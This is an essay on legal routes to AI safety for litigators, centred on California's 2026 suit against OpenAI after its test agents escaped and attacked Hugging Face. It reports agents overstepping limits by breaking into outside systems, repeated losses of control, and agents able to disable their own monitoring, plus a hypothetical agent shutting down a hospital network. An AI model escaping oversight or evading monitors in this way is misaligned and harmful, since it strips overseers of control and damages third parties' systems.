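In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At a conference that month, he called AI safety "a top priority" and said his office was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). At the end of the month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a wider investigation of incidents involving its models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

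About seven weeks later, on 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the lawsuit as the first a state has brought specifically over the cyberattacks.

The first of two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Much of it concerns the difference between what OpenAI told people and what it did. In California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers allege that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while it removed safeguards from experimental models. They also allege that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later,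 from Hugging Face. The state also treats the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems as a violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who depends on a networked computer, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing this way.

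Both claims depend on showing that the attack was more than a freak accident. The state's strongest evidence is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. That is little evidence for a state that can compel it, although the investigation did get OpenAI to disclose the loss-of-control incidents.

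Bonta wants a court order against the alleged practices, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through them, its profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But judges can count violations differently, and in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The court order matters more for safety than the money because it could change how OpenAI tests its next model.

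OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also lists the steps he said the company has taken since July, including stronger safeguards, detailed technical and independent reports, and a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He has a point about the other developers, since four nonprofits had sued five developers, including OpenAI, under the same statute four days earlier in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But a company can't normally escape liability by showing that its rivals did the same.

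More worryingly, the state has relied heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures in its case against the company. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites a company report from October that internal agents could disable their monitoring, and a research paper from November on why more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious general counsel at another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer. State lawyers could reduce this risk by giving companies clear credit in settlement talks for prompt disclosure and seeking the heaviest penalties for concealment.

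No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK described the case. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated the claims in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags". Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal response may not come until mid-December or later. OpenAI will probably argue first that the state's allegations, even if all proved, would not show that it broke any law.

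### Whether the state needed an AI statute

California didn't need an AI-specific statute to bring this case. The title page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the section of the state's Civil Code on ending public nuisances, which dates from 1872. An AI statute could still support such a case, because breaking almost any other law counts as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

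SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework might have applied to some of the facts, since Bonta's lawyers accuse OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. Its maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is 400 times that of the older laws. But when the attorney general sues, SB 53 provides only for penalties, while the older laws expressly let a judge order a company to change its conduct. A state lawyer who wants safer testing therefore has good reason to start with the older laws.

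General laws also have weaknesses. OpenAI can say that a word like "robust" is an opinion that nobody could prove false. The nuisance claim is riskier, because courts disagree about how far the doctrine reaches. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive, holding paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when the companies knew it was poisonous. The companies settled for $305 million, but only in 2019, after local governments had begun the case in 2000. AI developers will replace their models many times during a case that long.

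Breaking into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did, looks more like a traditional nuisance than selling a medicine does. The state could also ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. To get one, it would have to persuade a judge early in the case that it would probably win and that waiting would do more harm than the order.

### Florida, the FTC and the EU AI Office

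Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, in what its attorney general called the first such case by a state. The complaint is about ChatGPT, a finished product, and the people it allegedly harmed. According to Action News Jax, it refers to two shootings whose alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning. OpenAI answered that its models had repeatedly urged both people to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police.

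The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law, the rules that judges have built up through cases. So Florida didn't need an AI statute either. The suit makes ten claims, and the relief sought includes an injunction, disgorgement (giving up profits from the conduct) and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*).

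Florida can call identifiable victims and their families as witnesses, which usually makes a case easier for a judge or jury to follow, but it still has to connect a chatbot's answers to what a user did. Causation is simpler in California's case, since the agents themselves carried out the attack, but the state has to persuade a judge to act mainly on the danger of something much worse. An injunction in Florida might make a chatbot safer for teenagers without changing how new models are tested. A lawyer who worries mainly about catastrophe would find California's case more useful, though Florida's may well help more people soon.

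The FTC has national reach and a long record of supervising technology companies. An official confirmed to Reuters that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC can demand documents, but it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek a fine if the company breaks it, as it did with Twitter.

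The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models itself and require them to reduce serious risks. The European Commission, of which the office is part, can restrict a model, have it withdrawn from the European market, or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't have to sue first, though the company can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

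| Enforcer | Main law | What it can obtain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court order, profits, $2,500 per violation | Proving that the conduct broke general laws |
| Florida | Consumer protection and common law | Court order, profits, up to $10,000 per violation | Linking a chatbot's answers to injuries |
| FTC | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Court order or settlement, with fines mostly for later breaches | Leaders answer to a president wary of regulating AI |
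| EU AI Office | AI Act | Direct orders, withdrawal from the market, large fines | Judging technical risks well enough to defend orders in court |

Few American litigators can take a job in Brussels, because most permanent posts there require EU citizenship. The AI Act still affects them indirectly, because a developer may find it easier to change a model for everyone than to keep a separate European version. The developer could instead delay the European release.

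### When the government attacks safety law

Government lawyers can also use the same skills to challenge AI laws. In January 2026, on the president's orders, the Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers can argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with federal law or is otherwise unlawful.

In April the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies guard against unintended differences between groups but exempted efforts to increase diversity. In May, before the law took effect, Colorado's legislature replaced it with a narrower one. Businesses and the state's own governor had wanted changes for two years, so it is hard to tell how much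 the federal lawyers contributed.

Colorado's law dealt with decisions such as hiring and lending, and the dispute left open whether federal lawyers could defeat a statute on catastrophic risk. SB 53 would be harder for them to defeat. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California law that affected pig farmers across the country, which weakens challenges based on interstate commerce. Even without winning in court, the task force may deter new safety laws, because a small state that expects to spend millions defending one may decide not to pass it.

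Political leaders can also undo a government lawyer's finished work, and the lawyer can't stop them. In December 2024 the FTC completed an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order because, it said, the order burdened innovation and the original complaint had been legally inadequate.

State politics look more favourable for now. Alabama, Florida and Pennsylvania have Republican attorneys general and California has a Democrat, so a change of party would not necessarily end a state's interest in AI cases. Money may be a greater threat to that interest. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The boom helped turn the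 state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a later attorney general might hesitate if one of those companies threatened to leave.

### Staff, pay and turnover

California's complaint lists eight lawyers below Bonta, and some of them probably have other cases. Anthropic's brief against the Pentagon listed about as many outside lawyers, and the company also has its own legal department. These counts are a crude measure, but another capable litigator would add noticeably to a team of eight.

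National and EU agencies have few staff for what they cover. The FTC had about 1,315 employees at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, and its chairman told Congress he planned to cut that to about 1,100. Its staff also handle mergers, fraud and privacy across most of the economy. The EU AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025, of whom only some were lawyers and only some worked on the most powerful models.

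Lower pay makes it harder for the government to recruit and keep lawyers. The maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, while Anthropic offers its regulatory counsel at least $335,000. A lawyer who leaves halfway through a case takes with them knowledge of thousands of documents, and some who stay may hope to work for a developer later.

Politics can drive lawyers out of a government office faster than low pay does. Reuters reported that 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the Justice Department's Federal Programs Branch, which defends the government's policies in court, left or announced that they would leave between the November 2024 election and July 2025. Some former staff described exhausting work and fear that superiors would ask them to mislead judges. Turnover figures for lawyers who work on AI in state offices are much harder to find, and the New York unit is too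 new to have a record.

### Whether government is where the power lies

A government office can compel a developer to produce its records or impose a fine, which no company lawyer or advocate can do, but a new litigator there will use only the powers that superiors approve. California Attorney General Rob Bonta decided whether to sue OpenAI. His staff had more control over which documents to demand, which statements to call misleading and how to describe the danger, and they will have further influence if a judge asks for a proposed order.

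Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, would affect some of this work much more than the rest. If the FRONTIER Act passed in its present form, New York's rule-writers could lose their main subject, while California's suit could continue because it relies on general laws. OpenAI might still argue that a detailed order on testing conflicts with federal policy. A safety-motivated lawyer who expects Congress to act should therefore prefer an enforcement job with broad consumer-protection powers to one that depends on a single state AI statute.

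The state's weak technical knowledge may be a bigger everyday problem. OpenAI's engineers know what the agents did, but the state must rely on what they disclose, on outside investigators such as METR, and on experts it hires. If Bonta's lawyers ask for the wrong safeguard, a judge could order OpenAI to spend money on something useless. Britain has roughly the reverse problem. Its AI Security Institute employs researchers who test frontier models, but no statute lets it force a developer to hand over a model or fix one.

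A litigator can learn a lot about AI in a year, though probably not enough to read a developer's system logs without help. Before accepting an attorney general's job offer, a litigator would do well to ask which technical staff can help with AI cases and how much of their time they spend on scams and data breaches.

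## How an advocate affects safety

A nonprofit's lawyers have to persuade a judge, an official or a legislator to act, and each needs something different from them. Scholars call this work "cause lawyering" when a lawyer chooses it to advance a cause as well as to serve a client.

### What each tool needs

A lawsuit is the most powerful tool but also the hardest to use. Once a case survives its early stages, even a tiny nonprofit can make a developer hand over documents and answer questions under oath. But the lawyer first needs a client with standing (the right to bring the case), which in federal court requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a judge can remedy. The lawyer also needs a law that lets this client sue, and money for what may be years of work. Plaintiffs' firms are usually paid a share of the damages, so they look for clients who have already suffered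 expensive harm. A nonprofit that only wants safer testing has no damages to share. California judges can make the losing side pay the lawyers of someone who enforced an important public right, but only after that person wins.

An advocate can file an amicus brief without an injured client, needing only the judge's permission and a case that somebody else has paid for. Such briefs are therefore cheap and common. The judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI accepted 56 of them on 6 November 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The parties do use such briefs, and OpenAI quoted 20, including one from the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Still, a nonprofit's brief is probably more likely to be useful in a case that few others are watching.

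A petition can succeed only if it goes to an official who already has power over the problem, as two attorneys general had over OpenAI's restructuring. Federal agencies must answer petitions for new rules, and the petitioner can challenge a refusal in court. In 1999 a group of nonprofits asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the agency's reasons were inadequate. The ruling came eight years after the petition, and the case met the requirement of standing because Massachusetts, a state losing coastline to the sea, had joined it.

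Draft legislation needs a legislator willing to introduce it, enough votes and a signature. Advocates can also find problems in other people's drafts. Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, noticed that Anthropic's leaked federal bill lists the power to halt a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but doesn't connect that item to the clause overriding state law. He suggested letting state attorneys general, as well as the Commerce Secretary, ask the Washington court to stop a model. A good lawyer can write comments like these in a day or two, and changing who may go to court could matter more than most lawsuits.

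### Risks that have not yet hurt anyone

If a nonprofit asks a federal judge to stop the internal experiment described earlier, with its 2% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, the judge will first ask whom the experiment has injured. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though it admitted that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". If the victims could be anyone in the United States, each person's chance of dying in the accident is about one in 1.7 million. Everyone also shares that risk, and federal judges usually leave such complaints to elected politicians.

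A small risk to each member can be enough for a large group to sue. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, although the rule raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by perhaps one in 200,000. The council had nearly half a million members, so the rule would probably give two to four of them cancer. This reasoning doesn't apply to the experiment, even if its expected number of deaths is higher, because there is a 98% chance that it hurts no member at all.

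The nonprofit could instead claim that it was injured itself because it spends money fighting the danger. The Supreme Court mostly ruled out that argument in 2024, holding in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that an organisation cannot gain standing just by spending money to oppose what a defendant does. California's courts are more generous. Private plaintiffs under the state's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's highest court counted staff time that an organisation had spent responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. The four nonprofits that sued five developers under this law in November 2026 will probably need to rely on *Aetna*.

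Even with standing, the nonprofit needs a legal claim. Negligence law compensates people for injuries, so a reckless experiment that has hurt nobody usually gives nobody a negligence claim. California's SB 53 didn't change this. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, ended one message announcing amendments with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The statute may still help after an accident, because a jury can measure a developer against a published safety framework, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

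An attorney general can sue to protect the public without first finding an injured person. An advocate trying to prevent a catastrophe will therefore usually achieve more by working with officials and legislators than by bringing a private lawsuit.

### The client and the cause

Advocates can solve the problem of standing by finding an injured client, but they may then pursue goals the client doesn't share. Derrick Bell described this conflict in *Serving Two Masters* (1976). Bell had supervised school desegregation suits for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. He came to think that civil rights lawyers kept asking courts for racial balance, often by busing children across a city, after many of the Black parents they represented had begun to care more about school quality. In Boston, Black community groups wanted better teaching to come first, but the lawyers felt bound to keep pressing for busing.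 Bell thought the lawyers were answering to donors and to their own belief in integration.

Defenders of the lawyers replied that thousands of parents will never agree on everything, and that a constitutional right doesn't lapse because some of the people who hold it would trade it away. That is a reasonable response to disagreement among clients, but it doesn't justify never asking them what they want.

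With a single client, the rules are stricter. Under Rule 1.2(a), the client decides whether to settle, and a lawyer can't avoid this by having the client promise in advance to refuse every offer. Under Rules 1.8(f) and 5.4(c), someone else can pay the lawyer only if the client gives informed consent, the client's information stays confidential, and the payer doesn't direct or interfere with the lawyer's judgment. So a foundation that funds a suit against a developer in the hope of a landmark ruling cannot order the lawyer to reject a settlement offer. But the lawyer will know that the foundation can decline to fund the next case.

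Defendants can exploit conflicts between a lawyer's interests and a client's. In *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986), Idaho offered a class of disabled children nearly everything they had asked for, on condition that their legal-aid lawyer gave up his fees. He accepted because the deal was good for the children, then asked the courts to award the fees. The Supreme Court upheld the waiver. A nonprofit that relies on fee awards can therefore win a good settlement for its clients and still lose money on the case.

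A lawyer who wants to set a precedent can look for clients who want one too, state that goal at the first meeting, and ask for public terms if the other side offers to settle. Even a client who agreed at the start may change their mind after two years.

### The families' suits against Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

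Garcia's case never reached a jury. Court filings on 7 January 2026 showed that the defendants had agreed to settle it and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the agreement was only "in principle". The parties did not publish its terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

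The families had good reasons to settle. They could get money without waiting for a trial and years of appeals, and they avoided the risk that a jury would blame something other than a chatbot for a teenager's death. They also avoided questions at trial from the companies' lawyers about their children's mental health and home lives. Later events strengthened the case for settling. By October 2026, the month before Garcia's trial had been due to start, Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, was in bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves anyone it owes waiting with its other creditors. Garcia could still have collected from Google if she had won against it.

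Other families, and people working on chatbot safety, lost an appeals court ruling they might have used on whether a chatbot is a product and whether its words are protected speech. The judge's 2025 decision doesn't bind other judges, but an appeals court's ruling would have bound federal trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, whether it helped or hurt chatbot safety.

They also lost the internal documents and sworn testimony that a trial would have made public, which other plaintiffs, journalists and legislators could have used. Testimony can be useful even when the person who obtained it loses. OpenAI beat its co-founder Elon Musk in a trial in spring 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company that May to give testimony from the Musk case to the plaintiffs in the copyright suits.

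Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats before it settled, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. The lawsuits probably contributed to the ban, but regulators and journalists were pressing the company at the same time. After the settlement, the company and the families' law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, said in a joint statement that they would keep working together on young people's safety.

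A lawyer at that firm who badly wanted a precedent had no right to hold out for one. An advocate also seems to have no right to ask a grieving mother to continue her suit for the sake of other people's children. Rule 5.6(b) does protect the cause in one respect, because it bars a company from settling on condition that the lawyer never sues it again. A client who sues several defendants can also sometimes settle with some and take the others to trial. *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that TikTok and Snap each settled a suit over social-media addiction in January 2026, shortly before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube to defend it. Garcia, however, settled with everyone she had sued.

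### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Advocates' best claim to success is in legislation. Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety protocols and build in a way to shut a model down. The amended version would also have required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to advise him. Wiener based SB 53 largely on their report. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

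The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it. These groups gave up a lot. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists most of the late concessions, and another from the California Legislature records the removal of the audits.

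| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Some types of critical safety incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only if harm results |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
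| False or misleading statements | Banned | Allowed if reasonable and in good faith |

The change to incidents mattered within a year, when the clause on loss of control over a model didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. Transformer pointed out that without audits, enforcement depends on whistleblowers and on what the attorney general can infer from incident reports.

It is hard to say who conceded what. Adam Billen of Encode told legislators that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others, according to a CalMatters transcript. When San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener days after the session ended, he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it could not answer questions about who had made individual edits. The Public Press also found that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a technology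 trade group.

It is also unclear how much credit the advocates deserve for the result. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a multi-year campaign by Wiener and the three sponsors, but the group was one of those sponsors and had an interest in saying so. Newsom had commissioned the report, and Anthropic supported the bill, so California might have passed some transparency law anyway. The sponsors' most valuable decision may have been to return after the veto with a weaker bill that the governor would sign. The concessions weren't necessarily permanent, because Illinois has since required independent audits.

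### What lawsuits do to companies

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains why rich companies tend to win in court. It distinguishes "one-shotters", who go to court once or twice in their lives, from "repeat players", who go often. A repeat player has specialists ready and knows how the local judges think. It can also settle the cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fight the ones likely to produce a good one, so the law gradually moves in its favour. Google is a repeat player, while Garcia is a one-shotter who would gain no money from a precedent. Galanter's theory fits that settlement well, though fear of a jury would also explain it.

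He thought one-shotters could do better by organising into groups able to plan over many cases. A nonprofit or a specialist plaintiffs' firm can plan this way for them, but it brings back Bell's problem, because the client may prefer money to the precedent the group wants.

The advantage may be smaller than the theory suggests. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues (1987) examined a century of decisions by 16 state supreme courts and found that the stronger side did better by only about five percentage points. But those cases had all reached a final appeal, so they would not include the dangerous ones that companies settled early.

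Climate lawsuits are the closest thing to a test of what this kind of litigation costs a company. *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (Sato, Gostlow and colleagues, 2024) covers 108 suits filed between 2005 and 2021 against companies listed in the United States and Europe. It compares how each company's shares moved from the day before the news to the day after with an estimate of how they should have moved given the rest of the market.

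Sato and colleagues found that shares fell by an average of 0.41% more than expected after a filing or a decision against the company. For the "Carbon Majors", mainly the largest fossil-fuel producers, the fall was 0.57% after a filing and 1.50% after an adverse decision. Cases with a new legal argument or in a new jurisdiction had larger effects. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.41% is $4.1 billion, or 4,100 times SB 53's maximum penalty.

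Nearly every AI safety case is new in that sense, which might make the effect larger. But the 2023 working paper by Sato and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from filings against companies other than Carbon Majors. AI companies' shares are also volatile, so a fall of half a percent might not trouble anyone. Even if a lawsuit lowers a company's share price, that doesn't show that the company is acting more safely. Sato said it was too early to tell whether lawsuits were substantially changing what big polluters did, according to The Guardian's *Big polluters’ share prices fall after climate lawsuits, study finds*.

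The larger fall after an adverse decision suggests that investors care more about losing than about being sued. If so, a weak lawsuit by an advocate puts little pressure on a developer.

A weak lawsuit can also damage other people's cases. In *Clapper*, Amnesty and other groups challenged secret government surveillance and lost. Companies have since cited the ruling against customers who sued after thieves had stolen their data but not yet misused it. A careful nonprofit can wait for better facts, but it can't stop a less careful lawyer from filing first. Waiting also costs money, and grants often last a year or two, while a major case can take five years or more.

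### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Suing or criticising a developer can also expose a nonprofit's own files. Musk, who was building a rival to OpenAI, sued to stop its change to a for-profit company. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the change but offered an early trial, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then filed a counterclaim accusing Musk of harassing it, and its lawyers began sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised the change. At least seven had received one by mid-October, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

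One went to Encode, which had three full-time employees. A sheriff's deputy delivered another to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Tyler Johnston, founder and only employee of a watchdog called the Midas Project, learned from his roommate that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal papers.

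Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces OpenAI's nine requests to Encode. Several were about Musk, including one about whether he had funded the group. But the fifth covered all of Encode's funding sources, and the seventh covered all its documents and communications about SB 53, which legislators were still debating. OpenAI also asked another recipient, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for its communications about SB 1047, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025).

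OpenAI's Jason Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas. He said that Encode had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and hadn't fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step and said that lawyers first ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. However, OpenAI had urged the governor's office to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed a federal safety agreement or joined the EU's code of practice.

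Part of this is reasonable. If Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI, that would have been relevant to the counterclaim, and lawyers' first requests are often too broad. But neither point explains why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about SB 53 that had nothing to do with Musk. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Three other recipients he knew of, including the Midas Project, had filed no brief in the case.

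No judge seems to have ruled on the requests to Encode. A group outside a lawsuit can object to a subpoena in writing, and whoever sent it must then ask a judge to enforce it. Encode objected, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon later said the period for gathering evidence had closed. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a magistrate judge restricted OpenAI's search for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and about Meta's possible part in it. That ruling wasn't about the nonprofits, although the judge had also voiced doubts about the scope of the evidence OpenAI was seeking.

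The subpoenas burdened the advocates even though Encode handed over nothing. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer refused him, at least one because of the dispute. His files also held confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and people will be less willing to talk to a watchdog if they think the company may read what they said. Calvin kept quiet for weeks so that the story wouldn't distract from the bill.

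When he did speak out, the criticism spread inside OpenAI, where Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Wiblin argues that outside pressure has worked remarkably well for the modest effort put into it, partly because AI companies fear losing their staff. In this case, however, Kwon kept defending the subpoenas.

The journalist Timothy Lee thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive outside lawyers and failed to supervise them closely. If he was right, an in-house litigator who read the draft carefully could have struck out the seventh request without weakening OpenAI's case against Musk.

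## What changing employers costs a lawyer

Suppose the litigator takes the developer's job. In 2027 one of the company's AI agents breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down the hospital's appointment system for two days. The litigator interviews the engineers, reads the logs, drafts the company's report to the state and negotiates with the hospital. Two years later the litigator wants to leave for the attorney general's office or the nonprofit, and both are preparing cases against the company over the incident.

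The litigator may take either job. The rules allow a lawyer to work for a former client's opponent, but they limit which cases the lawyer can work on there, what the lawyer can tell new colleagues and sometimes which cases those colleagues can take.

### Duties to the old client

Model Rule 1.9(a) bars a lawyer from representing someone against a former client in "the same or a substantially related matter" unless the former client consents in writing. The ban has no end date. The litigator therefore can't sue the developer over the hospital on behalf of the patients or the state.

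ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice AI Edition Supplemental Materials* (2024), from an association of company lawyers, includes the official comments. Under them, two matters are substantially related if they involve the same dispute, or if there is a substantial risk that confidential facts from the old job would materially help the new client. The company doesn't have to reveal those facts to prove the matters are related, because a judge can infer what the lawyer probably learned from the kind of work they did.

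A case about a new incident is harder to judge. Knowing a company's general policies and practices ordinarily doesn't bar a lawyer from a later case against it, but knowing specific relevant facts ordinarily does. Suppose the company's AI agents break into a bank's systems in 2029. If the litigator knows only that engineers review monitoring alerts each morning, they could probably represent the bank. They couldn't if they know that engineers switched the alerts off in 2027 to save money, and the alerts were still off in 2029.

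Information can also go out of date, which should help lawyers who leave AI developers, because a developer may have replaced both the model and its monitoring software by the time of a later case. But courts may be stricter with a lawyer who shaped the company's practices. In *Farris v. Fireman's Fund* (2004), a California appeals court disqualified a lawyer who had spent years helping an insurer decide how to handle claims and then sued it over a claim he had never worked on. Regulatory counsel who wrote a developer's safety framework could face the same argument in a later case about that framework.

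Rule 1.9(c) protects a former client's information even when nobody is suing. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* explains that the ban on disclosing it lasts forever, with the narrow exceptions described earlier. A lawyer may still use the information in ways that don't disadvantage the former client, or once it is generally known. In California, a fact isn't generally known just because it is in a public record, according to a comment in the State Bar of California's *Rules of Professional Conduct*. A journalist could therefore quote an embarrassing email from an obscure court file while the litigator still had to keep it confidential.

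Giving up legal practice doesn't end these duties. Kenneth Goldman represented a property company, Oasis West Realty, that wanted Beverly Hills to approve its redevelopment of a hotel site. After the work ended, he campaigned for a referendum against the project as a local resident, without a client. In *Oasis West Realty v. Goldman* (2011), California's Supreme Court let the company's lawsuit against him go ahead. The court decided only that the company had shown enough to continue, not that he had misused any secrets. A litigator who left an AI developer for a policy job and campaigned against a plan they had helped the company get approved would run a similar risk.

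### When the conflict spreads to colleagues

Under Rule 1.10, one lawyer's conflict of interest normally extends to every lawyer in the same firm, which lawyers call imputation. A "firm" here includes a company's legal department and the lawyers at a nonprofit.

The ABA's version lets a firm avoid imputation by screening the lawyer it hires. The firm must keep the lawyer away from the case from the start, pay them no part of the fee, tell the former client in writing how the screen works, and certify its compliance on request. A firm can screen even a lawyer who led the other side's work.

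California lets a firm screen a newly hired lawyer only if the lawyer did not "substantially participate" in the old matter. That depends on the lawyer's level of responsibility, how long they worked on it, and their contact with the client and exposure to its secrets. The State Bar of California's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* (2018) defends this limit as a way to let lawyers change firms without putting someone who holds sensitive secrets in the opposing party's firm. It counted 18 other jurisdictions that allowed screening broadly and 14 that allowed it only in limited situations.

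The litigator ran the developer's response to the hospital incident, so California would not let a new employer keep a case about it by screening the litigator from that case. If a nonprofit's five lawyers already represent the patients when it hires the litigator, who knows the most about what happened to them, all five must stop representing the patients unless the developer consents.

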